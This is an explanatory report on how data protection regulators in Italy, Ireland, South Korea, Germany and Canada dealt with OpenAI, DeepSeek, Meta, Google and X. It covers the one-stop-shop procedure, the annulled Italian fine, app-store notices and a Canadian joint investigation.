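The EDPB set up a task force on ChatGPT on 13 April 2023 in response to the Italian order (Orlando, 2023). Several national authorities were investigating OpenAI, and without a lead authority they could have reached conflicting conclusions. The task force let them exchange information and work out a common reading of the law. When the Garante formally accused OpenAI of breaches in January 2024, it promised to take the task force's work into account (Garante, 2024).

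The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) appeared that May, 13 months after the Garante set its conditions. It dealt with questions such as whether developers may lawfully scrape the web for training data. It found OpenAI's warnings to users about false output helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). Inaccuracy was one of the Garante's original objections, and the authorities thought the changes of April 2023 had not resolved it.

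The report gave preliminary views and left each authority free to reach its own conclusions, as PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) explains. It did not order OpenAI to do anything.

### Was the order disproportionate?

Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, complained that young people and companies were using ChatGPT for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. Jeremy Bertomeu, one of the economists who studied share prices, said that the Garante had acted "without any consultation of affected parties or elected officials" and that regulators should always weigh costs and benefits first (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*).

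Asking elected officials for approval would fit badly with the authorities' independence. The rest of Bertomeu's criticism is stronger. Recital 129 of the GDPR says that an authority's measures should be necessary and proportionate, should avoid excessive inconvenience, and should come only after the party concerned has had a chance to be heard. The Garante heard OpenAI only after the order had taken effect.

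The Garante's defence is that the restriction was urgent. In Decision 112, it said that ChatGPT exposed children to unsuitable answers without any filter, and that OpenAI was using people's data without a legal basis. The restriction was provisional, and the Garante suspended it as soon as OpenAI had met the first seven conditions, reasoning that the urgency had passed.

Decision 112 does not explain why the matter could not wait a few days for a meeting of the Garante's members. ChatGPT had been public for four months, and the faults the order lists had existed throughout. The leak was new, but OpenAI had already fixed it, and the order does not mention it. The danger to children was the best argument for acting at once, yet the Garante accepted an age gate that a child could pass by entering a false date of birth, and waited until the autumn for anything stronger.

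Another objection, raised by Scudiero (2023) in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, was that verifying ages takes more AI and complicates the handling of personal data. OpenAI's arrangement with Yoti reduced this problem, since OpenAI received neither the selfie nor the identity document. But to use the chatbot, users still had to give another company one of these or their card details.

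The Garante could have set the same conditions with a deadline and left the service running. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have met them as quickly. The restriction may have sped it up, since OpenAI met the seven conditions for returning to Italy before they were due. The only condition it carried out without the Garante's agreement was the newspaper campaign, which fell due after the service had returned. But OpenAI had also contacted the Garante within three days of closing the service, and it chose an age verification system on time after ChatGPT was back. A short deadline with a credible threat of restriction might have obtained most of the same changes without cutting off users, though the Garante would have had to carry out the threat if OpenAI had missed the deadline.

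## Who is in charge once a developer opens an office in the European Union?

Under a GDPR rule called the one-stop-shop, a developer with its main EU office in one member state answers chiefly to that state's data protection authority, its lead authority. For most large American technology firms, this is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). OpenAI came under the rule in February 2024. Italy's data protection authority fined it €15 million nine months later, but a court in Rome annulled the fine because the DPC was already in charge of the case when the fine was issued. The DPC has achieved most of its known results with AI developers through negotiation, often before a product reached European users.

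### How a complaint travels through the one-stop-shop

A company with no establishment in the EU cannot use the one-stop-shop. The authorities of all 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) may investigate it separately, even if it has appointed a representative in one of them.

If a company has offices in several member states, its main establishment is normally its central administration in the EU. If a different EU office decides why and how the company processes personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that office is the main establishment instead. The EDPB said in February 2024 that a central administration qualifies only if it makes such decisions. A company with offices in Dublin and Paris therefore has no main establishment in the EU if managers in San Francisco make all of these decisions. A company with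 a single EU office can use the one-stop-shop through that office if its processing substantially affects people in more than one member state.

Suppose ChatGPT tells people that the Polish rower once served a doping ban, and she complains. Now that OpenAI has an establishment in Ireland, her case would go through these steps:

1. She complains to the Polish authority, which passes the case to the DPC but stays involved as a "concerned" authority.
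2. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to all the concerned authorities.
3. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned" objection. If nobody objects, the draft binds them all.
4. If the DPC accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two more weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, the dispute goes to the EDPB.
5. The EDPB settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority within a month, or two months if the case is complex. If it cannot reach that majority, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
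6. The DPC has a month to adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's ruling. OpenAI can challenge that decision in the Irish courts.

The other authorities can use this procedure to overrule Ireland. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports that authorities including those of Germany, France and Italy objected to the DPC's draft decision on what WhatsApp told people about their data. The DPC did not accept the objections, so the EDPB decided the matter and required a significantly higher fine than the DPC had proposed. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021.

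A national authority can still act alone in a few situations. It may handle a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, or that concerns only an establishment there, unless the lead authority takes the case over. It may also step in if the lead authority declines a case. In an emergency, it may impose provisional measures under Article 66 and ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision to make them last. Norway's authority used these powers in 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from showing people in Norway advertising based on their behaviour without their consent. It then asked the EDPB for a decision, and the EDPB told Ireland's authority to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area.

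### OpenAI's move to Ireland

OpenAI had no EU office when it launched ChatGPT, so the Garante could restrict the service in 2023 without consulting anyone. The table shows how that changed.

| Date | Event | Who could act against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Every national authority, for people in its own country |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms a company in Ireland | Every national authority |
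| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues its urgent order | Every national authority |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally accuses OpenAI of breaches | Every national authority |
| 15 February 2024 | The DPC recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment | Ireland takes the lead |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante decides to fine OpenAI €15 million | Disputed between OpenAI and the Garante |
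| 18 March 2026 | The Court of Rome annuls the fine | Ireland, according to the court |

Forming an Irish company did not by itself bring OpenAI under the one-stop-shop. OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023 and later told users that OpenAI Ireland would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area and become the controller of their data on 15 February 2024. ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* interpreted the change as an attempt to reduce friction with European regulators. OpenAI had formed the Irish company four days after the leak that prompted the Italian inquiry, but PPC Land notes that the timing may have been a coincidence, and the court made no finding about motive. A company with millions of European customers also has other reasons to open an office there.

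The Garante continued its case after February 2024. It received OpenAI's written defence in March, held a hearing in April and reached its decision in November. Chiara's (2025) case note records that the decision was published on 20 December. The Garante found breaches over the unreported leak, the legal basis for training, what OpenAI told people, age checks and the 2023 information campaign. AFP's *Italy fines OpenAI 15 million euros after ChatGPT probe* (2024) quotes the Garante as saying that the amount reflected the company's "cooperative attitude", so the fine would apparently have been larger if OpenAI had been less helpful. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

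OpenAI appealed. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee from a bank or insurer for the full €15 million, which it did in May. Italy could therefore have collected the money if it had won. No European regulator has obtained a similar guarantee from Clearview. A company that wants to stay in the European market has to take its fines seriously, which gives it good reason to contest them in court.

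### Why the court annulled the fine

The GDPR does not say what should happen to a pending case when the company acquires an EU establishment. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) filled the gap with the EDPB's Opinion 8/2019, which it described as an authoritative guide to interpretation, though not a primary source of EU law. According to the opinion, a company that sets up its main or only EU establishment during an investigation benefits from the one-stop-shop, and the case moves to the new lead authority. The company can no longer change who is in charge once an authority has adopted a final decision.

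On this reading, the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but should have sent it to the DPC as soon as the DPC recognised OpenAI Ireland. It sent only its material on breaches it thought were still going on, and kept its material on those it considered finished before 15 February 2024. It defended this division by citing paragraph 16 of the opinion, where the EDPB wrote that the question arises "mainly" with continuing infringements. The court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It read the passage merely as an observation that a long-running breach is more likely to overlap with a change of establishment.

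The court also thought the Garante's division would be unworkable, because lawyers can disagree about whether a breach is over. If a developer trained a model without a legal basis, for example, the breach might have ended with the training, or it might last as long as the developer uses the model. A court would have to answer such questions before it knew which authority could hear the case. Several authorities could also end up with different parts of one case, as had happened with OpenAI.

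The Garante also argued that the rules in force when OpenAI committed the breaches should determine who was in charge, and Ireland had no lead role then. It relied on the maxim *tempus regit actum*, which means that the law of the time governs an act. OpenAI applied the same maxim to the date of the fine. The court found the maxim irrelevant because OpenAI had acquired an establishment in the EU between the breaches and the fine, but the GDPR itself had not changed.

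The court listed the situations in which a national authority may act alone and held, with little explanation, that none of them applied. That conclusion is easy to accept, because ChatGPT affected people throughout the EU and a fine imposed 19 months after an urgent order is not a provisional measure. The court found further support in the fact that other authorities had handed their files on OpenAI to Ireland after February 2024. It left each side to pay its own legal costs because the question was new.

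The Garante had better support for its reading than the judgment suggests. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) cites a footnote in the 2024 report of the EDPB's ChatGPT task force. Under the footnote, authorities should transfer pending proceedings to the lead authority where infringements are "continuing or continuous". That condition would have been odd if the authorities thought every pending case had to move.

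OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court decided only the one about competence. It left nine undecided:

- whether the breaches were continuing ones even by the Garante's own account, so that they belonged to Ireland in any case
- whether the GDPR applied to OpenAI from the day it launched ChatGPT
- whether OpenAI should have notified the Garante of the leak
- whether it had broken the rules on identifying a legal basis for training
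- whether it had told people enough about its use of their data
- whether it should have had a system for checking ages
- whether the Garante could punish it over the 2023 information campaign
- whether the €15 million fine was lawful and fair
- whether the order for a new, six-month campaign was proportionate

Neither OpenAI nor the Garante has therefore shown whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully. OpenAI's argument that a developer's work before its European launch falls outside the GDPR also remains unresolved.

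### Can Ireland judge what OpenAI did before it had an Irish office?

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations now. The law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the DPC to take them up in cooperation with the other authorities, and concludes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the case file "merely changes hands". Christakis and Monga doubt this in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026). They argue that a lead authority gets its powers from the company's establishment in its country, so Ireland may have no power over breaches that ended before OpenAI was established there. If they are right, the Rome judgment took the case from Italy without transferring it to another authority.

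The GDPR's wording gives their argument some support. A lead authority is in charge of "cross-border processing", which by definition must take place in the context of an EU establishment's activities, and OpenAI had no such establishment when it trained and launched ChatGPT. But the same wording also suggests that Italy never lost authority over the case, because the one-stop-shop would then not cover the launch. Under Opinion 8/2019, the new lead authority should continue a transferred case, which only makes sense if it has the power to finish it. Either Italy kept that power or Ireland acquired it, because a reading that leaves neither with it would defeat the opinion's purpose. The court also noted that the EDPB wanted to avoid cases in which no authority considers itself in charge.

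Christakis and Monga warn that other companies could exploit the judgment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. If it set one up and an authority recognised it a month before another authority was due to impose a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would block that fine and every other pending one. Renting an office would not be enough. OpenAI also had to transfer responsibility for its European users' data to its Irish company, which was recognised almost 11 months after it was formed. Still, a large fine takes years to prepare, which gives a well-advised company time to make these changes. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

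The Garante could have appealed to a higher Italian court. In March 2026 it said it could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasons, which became public on 28 May. No appeal had been reported by early December. The Garante has taken the decision off its website, describing the removal as temporary.

It is also unclear what Ireland has done with the files it received. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists three new inquiries that the DPC announced that year, none of them into OpenAI. By March 2026, three years after the first investigations, no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. Its author recalls a call shortly after the Italian fine in which a representative of another authority said that its decision on OpenAI was ready and should appear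 imminently, but it had not appeared by the time of the article. OpenAI's move to Ireland may explain this, although the author also wonders whether the political mood had turned against regulation.

### What Ireland obtains by negotiation

In its voluntary reviews of AI products, the DPC reads a company's description of the product and its assessment of the risks to people's data, then replies with recommendations. It reviewed about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to the announcement of its September report (Data Protection Commission, 2026). The companies included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, as well as DeepSeek, for which Ireland is not the lead authority. AI is only part of the DPC's supervision work. *A Record Breaking Year*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, reports 1,222 supervision cases of all kinds in 2025, 298 of them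 with multinational technology companies.

The best-known early result was a delay to Google's chatbot Bard, the forerunner of Gemini. By May 2023 Google had released Bard in about 180 countries, but not in the EU, where it planned to launch in June. The DPC said that Google had not given it a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data, and Google put off the launch. Bard opened to users in the EU on 13 July, after Google agreed to explain its use of data more clearly, give users more control and report back to the DPC after three months. The DPC had issued no order and imposed no fine. A delay harms a company from the first day, especially when its rivals are already on the market, and the company cannot postpone that harm by appealing.

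In June 2024 Meta was about to train language models on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. After talks with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), it agreed to pause. The DPC used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on how the GDPR applies to AI models, which the Board adopted in December. Meta started training in May 2025, almost a year late. The Cross-Border Data Forum article says that by then Meta had introduced clearer notices, better ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The article concludes that these conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original plan. That may overstate the change, because Meta still trained on public posts without asking for consent, and people who wanted to keep their posts out had to object. But if the DPC had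 found fault only after the training, it would have had to deal with a finished model.

**X.** In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before. X suspended the processing and then agreed in September to make the suspension permanent, which ended the proceedings. The undertaking covered posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August 2024, so it did not settle what the company could do with later ones. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' data for training. In February 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced a separate inquiry into sexualised images made with Grok.

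X's case also helps explain why other companies cooperate. The DPC's reviews are voluntary, but a company with an office and staff in Dublin knows that the DPC can open an inquiry or go to court if it ignores the advice.

**AI agents.** The DPC published its most recent result on 4 December 2026. An AI agent is more useful if it can read its user's email and direct messages. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on messages their agents extracted this way, but they have promised the DPC not to, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion and a breach of the GDPR. The people who most need protection are those who write to someone with an agent. If the rower emails a teammate about an injury, and the teammate has connected an agent to his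 inbox, she probably doesn't know the agent exists and cannot realistically object.

The promises cover only training, so the teammate's agent may still read her email to answer it. Several companies have also made commitments about not training on special category data, such as the details of her injury, but the DPC says talks on this are continuing. It did not name the companies or publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular company is keeping its word. They have to rely on the DPC, which says it will monitor the commitments and take further action if necessary.

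These companies gave up training data that would have been hard to get elsewhere, and did so within weeks, before any formal decision. Regulators also have an unusually easy case against training on private messages. A company would struggle to argue that people expect it to train on messages they sent to somebody else, whereas the use of public posts is open to dispute.

### Slow cases and unpaid fines

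Ireland has imposed more in GDPR fines than any other country but has collected very little of them. Its Data Protection Commission (DPC) reports fines of €4.04 billion since May 2018. According to PPC Land, the Austrian group noyb said in 2025 that the DPC had collected only 0.6% of its fines. If that share applies to the whole €4.04 billion, the DPC has collected about €24 million.

Unlike Clearview, companies with Irish subsidiaries have assets that Ireland can reach. But fines from Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) become payable only once a court has confirmed them, and companies appeal against the large ones. TikTok appealed against a fine of €530 million, which made up nearly all of the DPC's total fines for 2025, as Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* notes. The money would go to the Irish treasury rather than to the DPC, which had a budget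 of €29 million for the year and 295 staff by the end of it. A single appeal by a large company can therefore take up much of the DPC's capacity.

Critics also complain about delay. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, somebody filed a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data. The DPC resisted investigating part of it, and the EU's General Court ruled against the DPC in January 2025, almost seven years after the complaint. Some critics suspect that the DPC is too close to the companies it supervises. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had spent nearly eight years at Meta, as the DPC's third commissioner. Noyb accused the DPC of having in effect never enforced the GDPR against the large American technology companies.

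That accusation goes too far, given the billions in fines and the case against X. It is also doubtful whether enforcement would improve if other countries kept their cases. Across the European Economic Area, only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Portugal's authority opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and imposed two fines, totalling €47,000. Large fines elsewhere can also be overturned in court. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. It largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

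The Data Protection Commission (DPC) defends its approach by arguing that supervision can change a product's design before the company has processed anybody's data. This argument is particularly strong for AI, because a discussion with the company before training can keep somebody's emails out of a model, while a fine imposed six years after the model's release does nothing for that person. The DPC says its reviews have brought significant improvements in companies' legal bases, their openness, the amount of data they use and their protection of children.

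The weakness of this defence is that the DPC is assessing its own work. The figure of 180 is the number of products it reviewed, and most reviews ended in recommendations, which a company may follow in full, in part or not at all. Outsiders cannot compare the original plans with what the companies launched, except in a few public cases such as Meta's. Negotiation also leaves the law unsettled. As the Cross-Border Data Forum article points out, every company in the market can learn the rules from a formal decision, whereas a private promise binds only the company that made it. A start-up in Warsaw that wants to train on its users' messages can read that the DPC considers this illegal, but cannot find a judgment confirming it.

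Companies have good reason to prefer Ireland. A developer that opens an office in Dublin replaces some 30 possible investigators with one that prefers to talk first and whose fines take years to become payable. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* treats the OpenAI judgment as an example of this incentive. But opening the office also puts staff, money and a legal entity within a European regulator's reach. How well this protects people in the EU depends on how willing that regulator is to use its powers.

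### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with a separate regulation on procedure, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 and applies from 2 April 2027. The regulation keeps the steps of the one-stop-shop and the role of the lead authority. It mainly changes how long a case may take and who is heard during it.

| Matter | Under the GDPR alone | From 2 April 2027 |
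|---|---|---|
| Length of an investigation | No fixed limit | Normally 15 months, with up to 12 more in the most complex cases |
| Straightforward cases | No separate procedure | A simpler form of cooperation, with a limit of 12 months |
| Admitting a complaint | Each country applies its own requirements | The same requirements everywhere |
| Early exchange of views | Other authorities may see the lead authority's approach only in its draft decision | The lead authority shares a summary of the key issues early on |
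| Hearing the parties | Depends largely on national law | Companies and complainants can both comment on preliminary findings |
| Quick settlement | Depends on national practice | An authority can close a complaint early if the company has put things right and the complainant does not object |

If these rules had applied to the rower's complaint about the invented doping ban, the Polish authority could not have rejected it for lacking something that only Polish law required. She could have expected the investigation to end within 15 months, or 27 at the longest. OpenAI could also have ended the case sooner by correcting the answer to her satisfaction.

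The early summary may be as useful as the deadlines. In WhatsApp's case, the other authorities formally objected only after the DPC had written its draft, and the dispute then had to go to the EDPB. If authorities discover their disagreements at the start, the lead authority can consider them while it still has time to investigate.

The deadlines do not cover the appeals that follow a decision, which account for much of the wait before a company pays. They also apply only to investigations, so the DPC has no time limit for its voluntary reviews. During a 15-month investigation, a developer may replace the model in question several times, and each replacement may use the same disputed data.

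## What did regulators obtain from DeepSeek, from OpenAI in Canada and from Meta in Brazil?

Regulators' results in these cases did not match their legal powers. Canada's federal privacy commissioner cannot issue binding orders, yet OpenAI gave him a list of commitments with dates. Within two months, Brazil's regulator got Meta to change its plans for training on Brazilians' posts, even though the daily fine was too small to matter to the company. Italy's regulator banned DeepSeek from processing data about people in Italy, but DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app and denied that European law applied to it. In the same months, DeepSeek made most of the changes that South Korea's regulator wanted.

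### Italy's ban on DeepSeek

On 28 January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, the Garante asked the two Chinese firms behind its chatbot how they handled people's data. They replied the next day that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and had removed the app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing data about people in Italy, with immediate effect. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) sets out this exchange and the order. Its accompanying announcement, *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025), describes the firms' answer as completely insufficient.

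The Garante relied on the offering test in Article 3(2)(a). It had found that people in Italy could still open DeepSeek's website and that registered users could still log in, and concluded that DeepSeek was beyond doubt offering them a service. This reasoning is weak, because access to a website alone does not meet that test. The app would have been better evidence, since DeepSeek had offered it in Italian app stores until that week.

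The Garante also found that the firms had failed to cooperate, had no representative in the EU, and had published a privacy policy that was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. It treated the storage of users' data in China as a breach of the GDPR's security rules. The order shows signs of haste, as it dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order itself.

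DeepSeek had removed the app before the order, so the removal was at most a response to the Garante's letter. Only the website remained, and DeepSeek ran it from China. The Garante warned of criminal penalties and fines, but it had no obvious way to impose either on firms with no office in the EU. In 2023 it had given OpenAI a list of conditions for lifting its ban, but it gave DeepSeek no such list. DeepSeek denied being in the Italian market, so it had little reason to ask for one. The Garante also opened an inquiry with the order, but it is unclear how that inquiry ended or whether DeepSeek ever stopped processing data about people in Italy.

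### DeepSeek's return in South Korea

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission can issue orders and fine a company up to 3% of its turnover. It sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, the day after the Italian order. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted in mid-February that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law when it launched. The commission advised it to suspend the app while it made improvements, and DeepSeek stopped new downloads on 15 February. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed available.

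The commission announced on 24 April that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without asking for consent or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. DeepSeek had sent what users typed to Volcano Engine, an affiliate of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance. It had not let users refuse to have their chats used for training, and had not checked whether they were under 14.

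By the time of the announcement, DeepSeek had stopped sending chats to Volcano Engine and had given users a way to opt out of training. The commission did not fine DeepSeek but recommended that it have the chats already sent to Volcano Engine deleted. New downloads resumed on 28 April, just over ten weeks after they had stopped, and DeepSeek now had a privacy policy in Korean.

DeepSeek therefore gave two regulators opposite answers about the same product within about two weeks. It may have cared more about South Korea than about Italy. The regulators' approaches may also have mattered, since the Korean commission offered a temporary suspension and a way to end it, while the Garante issued a ban two days after its first letter. But the ban cannot explain DeepSeek's answer to the Garante, because DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied to it before the ban was issued.

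### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did not comply. On 27 June, Kamp announced that she had reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

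The GDPR allows a company to send personal data to another country only if the data stay well protected there, and Kamp objected that DeepSeek's transfers to China did not meet this condition. The EU has not recognised China's protection as adequate, and DeepSeek had not convinced Kamp that it provided equivalent safeguards. Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data held by Chinese companies, and users in Germany have no effective legal remedy in China. Kamp had a stronger case than the Garante that the GDPR applied, because the app had a German description in both stores and people could use it in German.

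Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore. Apple and Google, by contrast, run their European app stores through Irish companies. Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which lets anyone report illegal content to the company that hosts it. The company must consider the report promptly and carefully, but it makes the decision itself.

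A notice puts pressure on a platform because the platform can become liable for illegal content it knows about and leaves up. But under Article 16, a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. That is easy with a stolen photograph but much harder with an app whose illegality depends on Chinese surveillance law and the adequacy of a company's safeguards, so Apple and Google ran little risk by doing nothing.

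In August 2025, two months after Kamp asked Google and Apple to act, the app was still available in Germany. *Berlin pushes back*, an article from the small outlet PULSE-Z, reported that Google had said, "We don't intend to remove the app", and that Apple had not answered Kamp. It is unclear whether either company has acted since. The app did leave the stores in Italy and South Korea, but DeepSeek had agreed to withdraw it there. Kamp is the only regulator known to have asked the stores to act against the developer's wishes.

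The method is also controversial in principle. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* warns that it could turn Apple and Google into something close to judges of complicated GDPR disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another on the basis of non-binding notices. The first objection is more serious. National regulators can already reach different conclusions about a company with no EU office, but they have to give reasons and their decisions can be appealed. An app store might remove a small developer's product simply because that is easier than investigating the complaint. Kamp reduced the risk of conflicting views within Germany by coordinating her notice with the regulators of three other states.

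### Why a block does not stop the model

Even if Apple and Google had removed the app, people in Germany could still have used DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the models without the company's help. After the Italian order, the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen noted that the model and its code were free to use and modify. The full R1 model needs powerful servers, but DeepSeek also released smaller versions that run on an ordinary laptop.

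The table shows who handles a user's conversations in each case, and therefore whom a European regulator could act against over them.

| How somebody in Germany uses the model | Who receives the chats | Whom the regulator can act against |
|---|---|---|
| Through DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek, in China | DeepSeek, which has no EU office |
| Through a German company's chatbot that runs the model on German servers | The German company | The German company |
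| On a laptop, for private purposes | Nobody else | Nobody, because the GDPR exempts purely personal use |

Kamp's objection does not apply to the second and third cases, because the chats never go to China. A regulator concerned only about users' conversations might even prefer people to run the model themselves. But if the concern is what the model learned about people from its training data, every copy has the same problem. Suppose a DeepSeek model had learned from a news site that the Polish rower once injured her back. Blocking the app in Poland would not remove that fact from the copies on other people's computers, and DeepSeek could not recall those copies.

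The US government restricted some uses of the published models under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, rather than under privacy law. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order, published on 20 October, also covers other companies' products that were developed using DeepSeek's technology (Cornelißen, 2026, *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden*). The government can enforce the order because it is addressed to its own agencies, but it does not apply to private users.

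A developer controls the weights until it publishes them. DeepSeek now plans to offer its strongest models for download only after safety tests, under a three-level scheme, according to *DeepSeek knüpft Modell-Downloads an Sicherheitsprüfungen* (Dobler, 3 December 2026). A regulator that wants to keep someone's personal data out of a freely downloadable model likewise has to persuade the developer before release.

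### How four Canadian regulators established jurisdiction over OpenAI

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into OpenAI in April 2023 after someone complained that the company had used their personal data without consent. The commissioners of Québec, British Columbia and Alberta joined in May. The four commissioners published their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026).

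OpenAI had no staff or office in Canada before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it argued that the Canadian commissioners had no authority over anything it did before then. It had made a similar argument in Italy, where the court annulled the fine without deciding the point. The Canadian commissioners rejected the argument. OpenAI acknowledged that it had developed ChatGPT partly with data about people in Canada or from Canadian sources. The commissioners considered this work inseparable from the commercial service that followed, and noted that OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still training on them.

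The Canadian commissioners had plenty of evidence that OpenAI had the "real and substantial connection" to Canada that the law requires, at least for the period after ChatGPT's launch. By January 2024, ChatGPT had several million monthly users in Canada, including several hundred thousand who paid for it. OpenAI's terms of service applied to these users, and their data travelled between Canada and the United States. Canadian courts had already upheld the provincial commissioners' jurisdiction over Clearview, which had far weaker commercial ties to the country.

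The commissioners linked OpenAI's scraping before the launch to the service it later offered, so their reasoning would not necessarily apply to a developer that scrapes Canadian websites and never offers a product in Canada. Québec's commission went further, holding that an invasion of privacy takes place where the people concerned live and that this was a sufficient link in OpenAI's case. If a court adopted that view more generally, Québec's law could apply to the imaginary company in Seoul that trains a model and has no customers in Canada.

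OpenAI also argued that privacy law did not cover answers that people generate for personal use. The commissioners replied that the personal-use exemption protects individuals, not organisations engaged in commerce such as OpenAI. In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, law professor Teresa Scassa (2026) found none of this surprising, but was disappointed that large American companies so regularly dispute whether Canadian privacy law applies to them.

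### What they found

The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. OpenAI answered questions in writing, and investigators interviewed its employees at its San Francisco headquarters, online and in Canada. They also tested ChatGPT between November 2023 and May 2024. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises the results.

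The commissioners accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but objected to how OpenAI gathered the data. Nearly all the data for the first stage of training came from crawling websites, including social media and discussion forums. These sites contain details of people's health and politics, false statements about others, and information about children. OpenAI left out some kinds of sites, such as pornographic ones, but the commissioners concluded that it still collected far more personal data than it needed.

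OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent to the scraping, which is consent a company infers from the circumstances. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners disagreed because people who posted on a forum years ago could not have expected a company to train a chatbot on their posts, and because some of the data were too sensitive for a company to assume consent. The three commissioners also thought that OpenAI should have asked for users' express consent before training on their chats. Québec's commission objected that ChatGPT's settings allowed training on chats by default.

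OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but had never measured how often they were right about people. Its warnings to users about accuracy were not prominent enough. The commissioners quoted an OpenAI co-founder who recalled that factual errors had been the company's main concern before the launch, and that it went ahead because ChatGPT seemed somewhat better than other models. They cited this as evidence that OpenAI had released the product before dealing with a problem it knew about.

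OpenAI had also launched the models without a final policy on how long to keep personal data. It kept scraped data for as long as it needed them to train new models, so there was no real limit. People who wanted to see, correct or delete their data had to prove that the data were about them. If the rower had a common name and the dataset did not contain her email address or phone number, OpenAI would tell her only whether the name appeared.

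### Where the four regulators differed

The four regulators agreed on most of the facts but reached different conclusions about whether OpenAI had put things right.

| Regulator | Can it issue orders? | Conclusion in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (federal) | No | Complaint justified; resolved if OpenAI keeps its commitments |
| British Columbia | Yes | Complaint justified and unresolved |
| Alberta | Yes | Complaint justified and unresolved |
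| Québec | Yes | Resolved on purpose, individual rights and accountability if OpenAI keeps its commitments; unresolved on consent and retention |

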